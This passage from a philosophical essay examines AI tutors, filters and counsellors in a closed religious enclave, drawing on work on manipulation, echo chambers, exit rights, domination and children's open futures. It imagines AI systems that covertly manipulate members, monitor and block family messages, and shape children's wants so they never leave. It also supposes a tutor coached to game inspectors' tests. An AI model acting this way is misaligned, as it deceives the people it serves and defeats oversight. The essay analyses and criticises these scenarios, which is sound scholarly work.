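Timed reassurance can consist entirely of true statements, as when the counsellor notices late-night searches and asks Clare about her grandmother, who loved her and prayed for her. The elders might compare this to a case in the encyclopedia's article, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, though helping her without manipulation would have been better. The comparison could hold for Ruth, who made a decision and asked for help keeping it, but not for Clare,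 who never made such a decision.

Even honest argument can become questionable if there is enough of it. AI systems out-argue trained debaters largely by writing more and faster. An AI counsellor could argue fairly with Clare every evening, hiding nothing and saying nothing false, until she was too tired to object. By Klenk's definition, this would be manipulation if the counsellor didn't care whether she agreed because she was persuaded or because she was exhausted.

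Some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation. When Clare's mother says she will cry for a year if Clare leaves, they both know that Clare is being pressured, so the definition based on hidden influence doesn't cover this case.

A government need not choose a definition before it acts. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence worries people and whether that feature is objectionable. Secrecy is the easiest feature to deal with. A government could require filters to mark what they remove, and require that adults be told when a system is monitoring them, without ruling on the age of the Earth. These requirements would not address emotional pressure such as Clare's mother crying, which nobody expects the law to prevent.

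### Missing voices and distrusted ones

Marking a cut helps only if members would take an interest in what was missing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear certain outside voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them, and they trust insiders far more. This distrust of outsiders is part of what makes someone a member.

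An enclave's filters would produce a bubble, while lessons on why geologists lie would produce an echo chamber. A bubble is fragile because its members have no reason to dismiss outsiders, so Clare might change her mind after one conversation with an honest geologist. But if her tutor has told her that outsiders will come with charts and friendly voices to steal her faith, a geologist who shows her a chart confirms the prediction. Nguyen calls this "evidential preemption," a term from Endre Begby. Clare discounts the geologist's objection because she expected it, and she trusts her tutor more for having predicted it.

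So an honest outside chatbot may help members of a bubble but could make things worse in an echo chamber. Malki, for example, knew of organisations that help people leave communities like hers, but her upbringing had taught her to fear them.

People in an echo chamber aren't necessarily stupid or lazy. We all rely on doctors and engineers whose work we can't check, and someone who was taught to trust the wrong people may reason well and be led further astray. Nguyen therefore thinks that people raised in an echo chamber may not be fully responsible for what they believe. To get out, they may have to rebuild much of their belief system, which could be more than we can reasonably ask.

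But distrust is sometimes right. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around him were corrupt and hostile to the truth. If AI-made media outside the congregation really are predatory, Clare's tutor is right to warn her about them. Nguyen objects to echo chambers because they discredit people just for being outsiders, however reliable those people are. A tutor that warned Clare about the companies selling companionship but let her judge the geologist on his record would not be building an echo chamber. It would also have to admit that it has an interest in what she believes, because her own elders employ it.

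### Everyone's values have causes

A defender of the enclave can accept all this and still ask why anyone should single out Clare. A woman of the same age in the city did not choose the causes of her values either. Her parents, school, friends and phone made her secular before she was old enough to judge whether to be.

Cyr argues that anyone who ever acts freely must do so for a first time, and must then act from a character they had no control over. If freedom required that control, they would have had to act freely at an earlier time, and at a still earlier time before that, back to before they existed. So either nobody is ever free, or people can act freely from values that something else gave them. Cyr takes the second view and concludes that even Mele's Beth may act freely. She is less free than someone who has spent years revising her own values, much as a novice tennis player has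 less control over her serve than an expert.

The hostile outside world makes the objection stronger. In the homeschool scenario, AI systems can test thousands of versions of an idea to find the ones people can't resist. The city woman's contempt for religion might then be as engineered as Clare's love of it, and the engineers probably cared less about her than Clare's parents cared about Clare. Outside media might also leave her unable to concentrate long enough to think anything through. A filter that kept such media out could give Clare more room to use her own judgment than the city woman has. The defender concludes that we can't discount Clare's approval because AI shaped it without also discounting the city woman's satisfaction with her open-minded life.

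One answer is that Clare's tutor shaped her on purpose. The encyclopedia's article on manipulation gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, who shoves a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes so that he misses his interview. The man can't excuse the shove by saying that bumps are inevitable, and the same goes for deliberate manipulation and the inevitability of influence. This is a good reply to elders who say they did nothing wrong, but it doesn't show that Clare's values are not her own. The rival would also have missed his interview if the crowd had pushed him out by accident. And the companies outside the congregation shape people on purpose too.

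It seems more important that the city woman's influencers want different things. One wants her money, another wants her vote, and a third tells her not to trust the other two. Almost everything that reaches Clare promotes the same values, and her tutor adjusts whenever she drifts from them. The city woman therefore has more chances to notice that someone is trying to influence her. But this is a difference of degree, and it could shrink. If she came to get her news, entertainment and advice from a single AI companion, she would be in a position similar to Clare's, but without a community around her.

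A better reply is to ask whether the person can still respond to reasons, wherever their values came from. This test applies the same standard to Clare and the city woman, since both have values with causes they didn't choose. It also plausibly explains what is wrong with brainwashing. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes a dispute over why manipulated people seem unfree. Some philosophers think it is because they lack ultimate control over what they do, while many others think it is because manipulation damages their abilities. If damage explains it, unchosen causes are harmless in themselves, and we should ask what Clare's upbringing did to her ability to think.

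### Whether members can still respond to reasons

One difficulty with this reply is deciding what counts as a reason. The geologist takes the decay of uranium as a reason to think the Earth is old, while the pastor takes a verse of scripture as a reason to think it is young. If we require members to respond to the reasons that actually exist, we have to say who is right, which a pluralist order is supposed to avoid. Christman and Mele require only that people can evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and change them accordingly. But if a tutor had taught Clare that any argument against the faith is a temptation, she would be following her own standards whenever she refused to listen. This weaker requirement therefore needs a further condition, that something could count against the doctrine by her own standards.

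Some commitments also seem entirely a person's own even though no argument would shift them. A mother who would love her son whatever he did hasn't been manipulated, and faith may be like this for some believers. A fairer test would be whether members can revise the factual beliefs that keep them in the community, such as that former members end up destitute or that outsiders can't be kind. Clare could love God unconditionally and still find out what happened to her cousin who left.

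The standard also cannot be very high. According to the encyclopedia's article on autonomy in moral and political philosophy, any plausible idea of basic autonomy has to cover most adults who are not suffering from serious disorders or living under oppressive conditions. Ordinary people respond to evidence slowly, and most conspiracy believers still believed their theory even after a conversation tailored to it. If we demanded more of Clare than of them, we would be treating her worse because we dislike what she believes.

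Someone can also have this ability and never have an occasion to use it. In a perfect bubble, Clare could be an excellent reasoner who would change her mind if she heard a good objection, but she might never hear one. Her abilities would be undamaged, but her approval would be no better evidence than Ruth's contentment behind her filters. A community can therefore rely on its members' approval only if they can respond to reasons and have some real chance of encountering them.

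Contentment would not show this, but other signs might, and outsiders could look for them without deciding whether the doctrine is true:

- Adult members can state a serious objection so well that the people who hold it would accept the wording.
- Members sometimes change their minds about the outside world, for instance after meeting a former member who is doing well.
- Members sometimes win arguments with the elders, and a rule changes as a result.
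- Adults who read the log of what their tutor cut still approve of how it taught them.
- Members' approval survives some months with the doctrinal filter and the counsellor switched off, while a guard against fraud and predatory media stays on.

No single sign is decisive, since a small, happy village might go for years without anyone winning an argument with an elder. Skill at calculus or openness to new evidence about crops is also weak evidence, because people can reason well about one subject and refuse to think about another. Bernard Berofsky, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on personal autonomy, describes inner states that undermine autonomy by persisting unaffected by a person's experience. The signs should therefore concern the beliefs that keep people in the community.

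Members could also learn to fake most of these tests. A tutor told that inspectors were coming could drill its pupils to recite the standard objections without considering them. It would be harder to coach the tutor itself to pass every test, because inspectors could run a copy of it with thousands of simulated pupils, some raising strong objections and others weak ones. The most revealing pupil might be one who believes the doctrine for a bad reason, such as a boy who is sure that God exists because his team won. A tutor built to teach good reasoning would correct him, while one built only to keep members would congratulate him.

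The inspectors could run the same test on the city woman's AI companion. If it praised whatever kept her talking, the elders would have a good case for filtering it out.

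## What freedom to leave requires

The elders have a simpler defence than their members' approval, which is that nobody is forced to stay. Clare, who grew up in the congregation with an AI tutor, could leave the village tomorrow and no law, guard or fence would stop her, but she doesn't want to. Many philosophers treat freedom to leave as the main protection that members of illiberal groups need. Whether it protects Clare depends on what it is meant to achieve, and whether it can still achieve that when nobody wants to leave.

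### What leaving is good for

Most obviously, freedom to leave protects unhappy members. A woman who can no longer stand the rules, or her husband, can go. This protection is worth having even if it is never used, so Clare loses nothing by not needing it. But it helps only people who think the community is making them unhappy. If an AI counsellor convinces a miserable woman every evening that her own lack of faith is to blame, she will pray harder and stay.

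Freedom to leave also puts pressure on leaders. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which people respond when a firm, party or country gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to improve things, which he called voice (Zucker 2022, *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*). Hirschman thought that leaders pay more attention to complaints from people who might otherwise leave. But he also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. He thought the Nigerian railways stayed bad partly because their most dissatisfied customers had switched to lorries. An enclave's elders might likewise have an easier time if a few troublemakers left in each generation.

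The possibility that members will leave can put pressure on a community's elders even if no one leaves for a century. A baker whose customers have been loyal for decades still keeps the bread good because they would go elsewhere if it got worse. But elders would escape this pressure if they could use AI to change what members wanted, because they could make members accept an unpopular rule instead of changing it.

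When members left, leaders used to learn that something was wrong and also suffer for it. AI could let them learn of a problem without suffering for it. A monitoring system could show the elders within a week that the women hated a new rule about dress, long before anyone left. Kind elders would be glad to know, but unkind ones could ignore the information without consequence.

When a member is free to leave, her staying is also evidence that she values her membership, as in the inference Weinstock describes. This holds only if she would have left had she valued it less.

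In each case, then, we need to know whether members would leave if they had good reason to, and we can't learn that from the fact that nobody wants to leave.

### Kukathas and Okin

Chandran Kukathas would say we are asking too much. He pictures a free society as an archipelago of self-governing communities in a sea of mutual toleration. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) explains that Kukathas regards the right to leave as the individual's only fundamental right. Any other rights either derive from it or exist only if the community grants them. In his view, a community need not value freedom or permit dissent, but it may not stop anyone from leaving.

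Kukathas asks so little because many people don't prize autonomy, and a state that made every group cultivate it would be imposing one contested ideal on all of them. He also thinks autonomy matters less than liberals suppose, even for people who prize it, since much of what they cherish came to them by whim or accident.

Kukathas also doesn't think it matters how members came to want what they want. "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free," he writes in a passage that Fagan quotes. In his view, freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences. His own example is Fatima, a Muslim wife and mother whose village confirms her view that her life should follow her religion and her duties. She feels no need to live anywhere else. He thinks she has liberty of conscience because nobody makes her act against her conscience, and he would presumably think the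 same of Clare.

How hard it is to leave makes no difference to this kind of freedom either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that on this view a woman remains free to leave a husband who torments her, even if she is very poor and terrified of the world outside. Some people accept that result. A 2010 Econlib blog post argues that Amish women are as free as other American women, although they are under intense social pressure and few of them leave. The writer finds their situation objectionable but far from awful, and says it would be a terrible crime if the Amish threatened violence to stop women from leaving.

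Formal exit should be taken seriously because a father who weeps when his daughter leaves is doing something quite different from one who locks her in. A government that couldn't tell them apart might treat any close family as a prison.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin, in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), argued that a formal right to leave is least useful to the people most likely to need it. In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young, and grow up thinking of their lives as service to a family. By the time a woman has grounds to leave, she may have three children and no income, and may never have imagined living any other way. Zucker adds that she may lose her property, custody of her children, and contact with her family and friends. Her brother has the same legal right but a far better chance of using it, so the leaders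 have more reason to listen to him.

Fagan gives an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. The women had the same legal right as everyone else to divorce an abusive husband. But they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband and that a woman becomes mature by marrying, and their parents would be disgraced if they came home. Fagan concludes that some people find it hard to leave because of who they are. To leave, such a woman would have to change how she sees herself. His argument requires only that some women experience their culture as the whole of their identity. If they do, we can't assume that everyone is equally able to leave.

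A defender of Kukathas can answer that these women are free but badly off, and that calling every misfortune a lack of freedom only causes confusion. But Kukathas tells the state to stay out of a community's affairs because members who are badly treated have a remedy, which is to leave. If some of them can't leave, they have no remedy, whether or not we call them free. Baccarini and Perhat, who share his aim of protecting conscience, similarly argue in *Living According to Conscience* that a right not to be coerced when one wants to leave is too little unless people also have the capabilities to leave.

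According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Galston thinks a meaningful right to exit has four conditions. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be psychologically independent (free from pernicious brainwashing and able to act on their conclusions), and be fit to take part in some other way of life.

Clare does surprisingly well on this list. She knows there is a city, can reason, and has learned enough mathematics to study anywhere. An AI tutor could give every girl in the village the same lessons as her brothers at no extra cost, which would remove one of Okin's main complaints. It could also give boys and girls different ambitions, with no outside teacher to notice. Galston's knowledge condition requires only that Clare be aware of alternatives. She could satisfy it while believing that the city is a ruin full of thieves, and her ability to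 assess alternatives would be of little use if everything she had been told about them were false. Whether she is psychologically independent depends on how her tutor shaped her desires.

### The people who stay

Suppose Clare's neighbour Miriam thinks women should be allowed to preach. She loves the congregation and doesn't want to live anywhere else. The elders tell her she can leave if she doesn't like it.

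The legal philosopher Leslie Green takes up this reply in *Rights of Exit* (1998). He observes that churches, families and universities restrict their members in ways that would be obviously unjust if a state did the same to its citizens, and that people who complain may well be told to "love it or leave it". We wouldn't accept that answer from a government, because letting people emigrate doesn't entitle a country to censor or beat those who remain. Kukathas points out that people may freely take on large risks. Green agrees, but says the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. For someone born into the congregation, it may not be less risky. A Canadian who moves to France with her husband and children may give up much less than Miriam would by moving alone to the city twenty miles away.

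Okin also thought that many women have good reasons to stay and should be able to get fair treatment without leaving. If their only right is to leave, it protects them less as they come to love their community more. AI that made members love the congregation more would therefore weaken their position in it, even if that love was entirely reasonable.

Zucker suggests that we think of exit as a matter of degree. A woman might withdraw from a single practice, or from one part of community life, and remain a member. Miriam might keep going to worship but switch off the evening counsellor. Ordinary strict communities leave some room for this because nobody can watch everyone. A man reads a newspaper when he goes into town, a woman often pretends to be ill on the night of the Bible class, and their neighbours choose to overlook it. If the elders used an AI system to monitor everything, they could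 make the community much stricter without changing its rules, because members would need permission to withdraw even in part.

Courts have sometimes protected members who wanted to stay. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992) involved Hutterites, Christians who live in farming colonies and hold their property in common. The dispute began with a patent on a hog feeder. Daniel Hofer Sr. claimed to have invented the feeder and refused to stop making it when his colony asked him to. The colony told him to eat and worship apart from the others, and when he refused this punishment too, it treated him as having expelled himself. It then asked the courts to order him, his sons and three younger supporters off its land. The judges refused because the colony had not given these members proper notice or a chance to answer, and they did not rule on whether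 the colony was right about the feeder or its religious beliefs.

The court thus protected members within the community without telling the community what to believe. If the elders wanted to exclude a woman because an AI system had flagged her as a doubter, a court could likewise require them to tell her about the flag and let her reply.

### What it costs to go

An earlier Canadian case shows how much leaving can cost even when nobody prevents it. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members expelled from the Interlake Colony in Manitoba after converting to another faith asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused. The Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a later tax case about similar colonies, quotes the majority's reasoning that the colony, although a prosperous farm, was "merely an arm of the church", and that no member had a right to its profits. Justice Pigeon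 dissented in *Hofer* on the ground that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion.

*Wipf* also sets out the terms of membership in such colonies. Members gave all their time and labour in return for their keep, including food, housing, medical care and schooling for their children. Anyone who left or was expelled could take nothing, not even property they had brought with them when they joined. A man of fifty who changed his mind about baptism was therefore free to leave, but he would have no savings and no home.

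A colony may have a decent reason for such terms. An Oxford University Press blog post (2013) discusses why some groups thrive by making their members reduce their outside options. It describes the economist Laurence Iannaccone's argument that strict rules keep out people who want the benefits of membership without contributing. A colony that paid every leaver a share would attract some of those people, and might have to sell its land if ten families left at once. But an enclave that lived on what machines produced would depend less on its members' work, so it would have less reason to make leaving expensive.

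Researchers have paid less attention to these costs than to the people who leave. *Religious Exit Costs* (2025) notes that there is little systematic theory about the forms the costs take. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political theorist Brian Barry offered a useful way to classify them, based on what a state can fairly do about each.

Some losses are *intrinsic*, meaning they are part of leaving itself. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, and no government can give them back. A guaranteed income would not reduce this kind of loss, but an AI counsellor could make it feel larger by reminding a wavering member of it every night. The loss mostly disappears for someone who has completely stopped believing. It is hardest on people who half believe, who are also the people a counsellor would spend the most time with.

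Other costs are *associative*, meaning that they arise when other people freely choose their company, for instance when former friends stop visiting. A liberal state can't force them to visit. These costs are probably worst for people born into a group. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports an interview study in which people born into new religions found it harder to leave than people who had joined. Many of those born into them delayed leaving to avoid a break with their parents.

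AI could make shunning much more thorough. At present a mother may phone her banished son when her husband is out. A system that monitored every call and message would detect this, and a filter could block his letters without her knowing he had written. The guaranteed income wouldn't reduce this isolation, and the end of work might make it worse. Many people who leave a strict community make their first friends at a job, and Clare would arrive in a city where few people had jobs.

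Barry calls costs *external* when a community has no right to impose them and a state may prevent or compensate for them. An example is a man losing his job because he left his employer's church. A guaranteed income would help most with these costs. A Hutterite who left with nothing would still receive a monthly payment, unless he had signed away his future payments as well as his past ones. The judges in *Hofer* disagreed about whether losing his share of the farm is itself an external cost. The majority thought that he had never owned a share. But a member who grew up in a colony had no chance to agree to better terms elsewhere.

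With AI, leaving would also bring some losses that Barry did not foresee. Clare's AI counsellor has talked with her since she was four and has a record of everything she has confessed. If she leaves, she loses the listener who knows her best, and the elders keep the record. Her mother is entitled to stop speaking to her, but it is harder to see why the elders should be entitled to keep the counsellor from her. They control it and could let her take a copy. They could also delete her confessions or make a legally enforceable promise never to publish them. These losses therefore look external, and a government could treat the elders much as it treats an employer who withholds a worker's last wages.

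Outside the village, AI could make leaving much easier. Malki, who left an insular Hasidic community, used a chatbot to think about jobs and how to tell her parents. An assistant could also help a man catch up on the schooling he had missed, translate for someone who spoke only Yiddish, find a flat, prepare a custody case and introduce people who had left similar places. Someone frightened of the city could ask what daily life there is like, or rehearse the conversation with her father many times. Charities already do some of this, but they have few staff, and a member has to find the courage to contact them. With an outside assistant and a guaranteed income, leaving might become easier than it has ever been, though members would still face the loss of their families.

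All of this helps people who are thinking of leaving. None of Barry's costs describes the situation of a woman who never considers it, since she has no decision to weigh them in. *Exit Cost Analysis* tries to include such people by counting indoctrination as an internal cost of leaving a religious community, alongside the external ones. This has the advantage of treating brainwashing as one obstacle among several instead of the explanation for everything. But a person can normally weigh a cost against a benefit. An indoctrinated member may never do so, and then no subsidy would help her.

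### What near-zero departure proves

If members can leave legally and without much hardship, but almost none do, we might suspect that something is keeping them in. We can estimate how strong that suspicion should be. Call a community *open* if members who had good reason to leave probably would, and *sealed* if AI would probably keep them in anyway. Suppose that a community is equally likely to be either kind before we look at how many members stay, and that 2% of open communities and 80% of sealed ones keep 99.9% of each generation.

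Suppose there are 1,000 communities, 500 open and 500 sealed. Ten of the open ones and 400 of the sealed ones would have 99.9% retention. If all we know about a community is that it has 99.9% retention, the probability that it is sealed is 400/410, or about 98%.

The 2% is a guess, and it matters more than anything else in the calculation. It seems reasonable judging by existing communities. The Amish are famous for keeping their young people and still lose roughly one in ten or more. People also leave good places out of restlessness or curiosity, so we should expect even a very happy village to lose more than one person in a thousand.

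The pastor could answer that the Amish lose people because their life is hard and their schooling ends early. Nobody has seen a community with excellent teachers, no poverty, good medicine and plenty of free time, next to a city full of machines built to cheat people. He might say that under those conditions 20%, or even 80%, of open communities would reach 99.9% retention.

| Share of open communities that reach 99.9% retention | Probability that a community with 99.9% retention is sealed |
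|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |

In the last row, open and sealed communities reach the retention rate equally often, so we can't use it to tell them apart. To choose a row, we would have to know how good life in the village is compared with life outside, and the pastor and the geologist disagree about that too.

The probability also depends on how common sealed communities are. If only one in a hundred were sealed, then even with the original 2%, a community with very high retention would have about a 29% chance of being sealed. A government that investigated every such community would be wrong about most of them.

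We also cannot infer a retention rate from one small village. If the true rate were 99.5%, there would still be about a 22% chance that nobody in a generation of 300 people would leave. An inspector who found that nobody had left in 25 years would not know whether the rate was 99.9% or somewhat lower. He would need data from several generations or many similar villages.

Other evidence could greatly change the result. Suppose the congregation let all its adults spend a year in the city with no filter and no counsellor, and nearly all of them came back. If an open community were twenty times as likely as a sealed one to allow this and see nearly everyone return, the probability that the congregation was sealed would fall from 98% to about 67%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would lower it to about 9%.

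The Amish already have a custom a little like this. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults*, describes *rumspringa*, in which sixteen-year-olds may spend a year or more breaking Amish rules and trying cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to join the church. This is a weaker test than a year away, because most of them still live at home and, according to Econlib, their parents watch them closely. But it provides information that a retention rate can't, because some of those who stay have tried at least a little of the alternative.

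### The contented slave

The elders might reject the calculation. They could say that freedom to leave doesn't require anybody to want to leave, just as a man with no interest in Portugal is still free to go there. On their view, if members can leave, it doesn't matter why none of them do.

Isaiah Berlin's work supports part of this reply. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later saw that this was a mistake, because a slave could then become free by ceasing to want anything his master forbade. That might make him happier, but it would not make him freer. Berlin therefore held that a person's freedom depends on the options open to her, whether or not she wants to take them.

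So the elders are right that Clare is not less free just because she doesn't want to leave. But by the same argument, they can't cite her contentment as proof that she is free. Her freedom depends on how open the option of leaving is to her. Berlin thought that openness came in degrees and depended, among other things, on how easily a person could take an option, how important it was in her life, and how far other people had deliberately opened or closed it.

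Clare could leave if she tried, but she will never try because the elders have hidden the life outside from her. They hid it so that she would not choose it, and Berlin cared about obstacles that people deliberately make. Ignorance alone is arguably no obstacle, since everyone is free to do thousands of things they have never heard of. The woman in the city has never heard of most of the communities she could join, but nobody hid them from her. If the elders had honestly told Clare about life outside and she had not been interested, her case would be like that of the man who has no interest in Portugal.

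Philip Pettit thinks that even an open door is not enough for freedom if someone has the power to close it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and unchecked, whether or not he ever does. The slave of a kind master is dominated even if he can spend each day as he likes, because he can do so only while his master stays kind. Pettit later used Berlin's own example against him. Berlin had argued that a prisoner can't make himself free by learning to like his cell. Pettit replied that the prisoner can't make himself free by charming the guard into unlocking it either, because he is free only when nobody has the power to lock him in.

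By this standard we need to know who controls the filters and the counsellor, and what would happen if those people misused them. We don't need to know why Clare stays or how many others have left. If three elders can decide what everyone in the village will be able to read the next day, they dominate the members, however gentle they are. Pettit counts manipulation as well as force as interference, so the elders can't defend themselves by saying they would never use force.

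One objection is that domination is everywhere. Parents have great power over small children, and the company behind the city woman's AI companion could change overnight what it tells her. Pettit would answer that laws and courts should check these powers too, and that a power that is really checked no longer dominates. The standard is therefore demanding for everyone, but at least it doesn't single out the congregation for its religion. The elders could work toward meeting it by letting an outside auditor see the filter's instructions, allowing any adult to turn the filter off, and letting members vote on changes.

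Now suppose the founders die, leaving an AI system that enforces their rules exactly and that no living person can alter. The elders can no longer interfere with Clare on a whim. If domination requires someone who could choose to interfere, it is unclear whether anyone dominates her, unless the machine counts as someone or the dead can dominate the living. Yet she has no more say over the rules than before, and there is now nobody she could persuade to change them.

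Pettit argues that people should control the power they live under, which suggests that adult members should be able to change the system by a vote. That would be a better safeguard than the elders' good intentions. But the system would have taught most of the voters since they were four.

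## What children raised by such a community are owed

Ruth chose her filters at forty, but her four-year-old son, Eli, hasn't agreed to anything. If Locke was right that parents cannot bind their children, Ruth's consent doesn't cover Eli, and a founder's consent doesn't cover his descendants. Clare, who is now thirty, started out in the same position as Eli. How much her approval counts depends a good deal on what her parents and the elders were entitled to do to her when she was small.

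We can't simply apply the standards for adults to children. Brighouse and Swift (2014), in *The Goods of Parenting*, point out that a child doesn't enter the relationship with her parents voluntarily and can't leave it until she is old enough to escape. They also think coercing and manipulating children is part of a parent's job. A good father locks up the bleach, keeps serving wholegrain pasta to a daughter who complains about it, and arranges her social life so that she sees less of a destructive friend. If he treated his wife this way, he would be overbearing. So a tutor doesn't wrong Eli merely by steering him without his agreement. It matters more where the adults steer him and whether he can change course when he grows up.

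### Keeping a future open

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an *open future*, meaning that they should reach adulthood with important life choices still available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, he divided rights into those that adults and children share, such as the right not to be assaulted; those that only adults hold, such as the right to practise a religion of their choice; and those that only children hold. The last group includes what he called rights-in-trust, which are adult freedoms that other people must protect until the child can use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) compares them to property held by a trustee, who guards it partly against the parents and partly against the child.

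Feinberg gives the example of a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk. Cutting off his legs would violate his right to walk down a pavement, even though he is still too young to exercise it. By the same reasoning, the elders could violate Eli's freedom of religion now, long before he is old enough to choose a religion.

The usual objection is that no upbringing keeps every future open. Feinberg sometimes wrote that education should give a child "as many open opportunities as possible", and no parent can do that. A boy who spends his childhood at the piano may become a concert pianist but will miss the chance to become many other things. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father who turns down its offer to baptise his daughter closes that option for ever but doesn't wrong her. The pastor could add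 that a girl raised in the city can never become a woman who has prayed with the same forty families since birth.

Most philosophers who use Feinberg's idea therefore ask only for a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that sensible but thinks the right then adds nothing, because we need some other argument to decide which options a child must have. In another paper, *No right to an open future*, he concludes that any sound claims people attribute to this right rest on the child's interests or on rights that nobody disputes.

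Millum's distinction between a child's preferences and her capacities, skills and options matters more for an enclave. An AI tutor might give Eli better capacities, skills and options than most city children have. He could reason well, know calculus and speak two languages, and at eighteen he would have a legal right to leave and a guaranteed income to live on. But the tutor would have made sure that he never wanted to leave. Feinberg derived the child's right to an open future from the rights of adults, and adults have no general right to stop other people from trying to change their preferences, as missionaries and advertisers do all the time. Millum infers that nobody can violate the child's right in advance just by shaping what the child wants. If so, the best-known argument for an open future doesn't cover shaping children's preferences, which is what an enclave's AI would be best at.

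But adults do have claims about the methods other people use on them. Millum thinks it would be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent so that he stopped wanting whisky, but not wrong to explain that heavy drinking causes cancer. He also thinks that parents who brainwashed a child until she couldn't think for herself would wrong her by stunting her capacity for autonomy. So even if Eli has no right to a neutral upbringing, he can object to how his tutor gave him his preferences.

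### How much parents may shape a child's values

William Galston gives parents the most freedom. He counts raising children in their faith as part of the parents' own *expressive liberty*, the freedom to live by their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) explains that Galston opposes schools that set out to make children autonomous, because the habit of questioning might spread into people's private lives and undermine the way of life they value. But he insists on basic rights and on the conditions for a meaningful exit described earlier, so he would not let the elders keep Eli ignorant of the city.

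The political theorist Rob Reich asks for somewhat more in *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in American Education* (2002). He thinks every child should acquire a minimal autonomy, the ability to examine the values she grew up with and to revise or reject them, with some real alternatives available. A girl who thinks hard about her parents' faith and keeps it has this autonomy, even if she doesn't enjoy examining it. Reich would allow homeschooling but have the state regulate it, since parents who teach at home can control nearly everything their child encounters.

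In *Creating Citizens* (1997), Eamonn Callan worries about servility, describing adults whose upbringing ensures that they go on deferring to their parents' idea of a good life. Such people may be clever and contented. Clare might do well on any general test of reasoning and still trouble Callan if she could not conclude that her parents were wrong about God. Ben-Porath reports that Callan sees schools that mix children from many backgrounds as a safeguard. An AI tutor at home does not provide this mixing, however much it teaches about other people.

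Brighouse and Swift argue that to develop well, children need particular adults who love them and have authority over them, and that parents have the rights this relationship requires. Parents also have a duty, they say, to raise a child who can judge her own interests and reject her parents' values if she sees fit. They think this is hard because parents naturally want to protect a child, to promote her good as they see it, and to hold on to her. Good parents learn to resist these wishes, but an AI tutor designed to keep children in the community would help parents act on all three.

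Swift's *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* applies this to faith. A mother who hid her religion from her son would be holding back something central to who she is, and he would have a colder childhood. She may say grace with him and follow her church's rules about food. If she believes he will be damned without faith, she can't ignore that belief and still love him openly, and she is bound to nudge him towards God. But she exceeds her authority if she deliberately tries to make him a believer. She must also keep his attachment to her from making other ways of life unthinkable to him or too painful to adopt.

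Swift defends influence that parents can't avoid without damaging their relationship with their child. His reasoning protects what Ruth does with Eli much better than what she has a machine do, because her love for him doesn't depend on software that removes the dates from his encyclopedia and changes Tuesday's lesson in response to what he asked on Monday. She could point out that Swift accepts parents who follow a religious text closely, as long as they judge for themselves that they should follow it. That would cover telling Eli which book she lives by, but it is harder to see how it would cover removing the other books without telling him.

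The philosopher Matthew Clayton wants parents to stay neutral between contested ways of life until the child can judge them. He compares a parent who passes on a faith to a surgeon who gives a comatose patient a new nose without waiting for her to wake up. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, replies that children aren't asleep. They start asking why at two or three, and a five-year-old may ask about the nature of God. She thinks parents may try to convince a child but not to control what the child ends up believing. Parents who keep to this encourage questions, tell the truth and treat other views with respect. They don't punish disagreement or make the child profess what the parents believe. They also make sure that people they don't control have a significant influence on the child.

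The congregation could not meet that last condition. The elders could order a tutor that was honest, patient and open to questions, and it might still win nearly every argument because Eli never heard from anyone else. But Hohl describes what parents may morally do, and she leaves open whether a government should enforce those limits.

### What the courts have decided

The American case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) prompted Feinberg's essay. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and the state fined them five dollars each. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It held that one or two years of high school would pressure the children to conform to a hostile way of life and substantially interfere with their religious development. It also said that the Amish had made a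 case "that probably few other religious groups or sects could make".

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because most of the children had not been heard. One of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against going to high school, so Douglas agreed with the result in her case. He wanted to send the other two cases back so a court could find out what those children wanted. He wrote that a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents and that nobody had claimed they were keeping a child out of school against her will. It did not decide what should happen if parents did that.

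Douglas's remedy works if a child's stated wish is evidence of what she wants. If a judge questioned every fifteen-year-old in the congregation, each might give Frieda's answer, because the same tutor had prepared them all. The judge would learn more from a child who had a chance to hear other people first.

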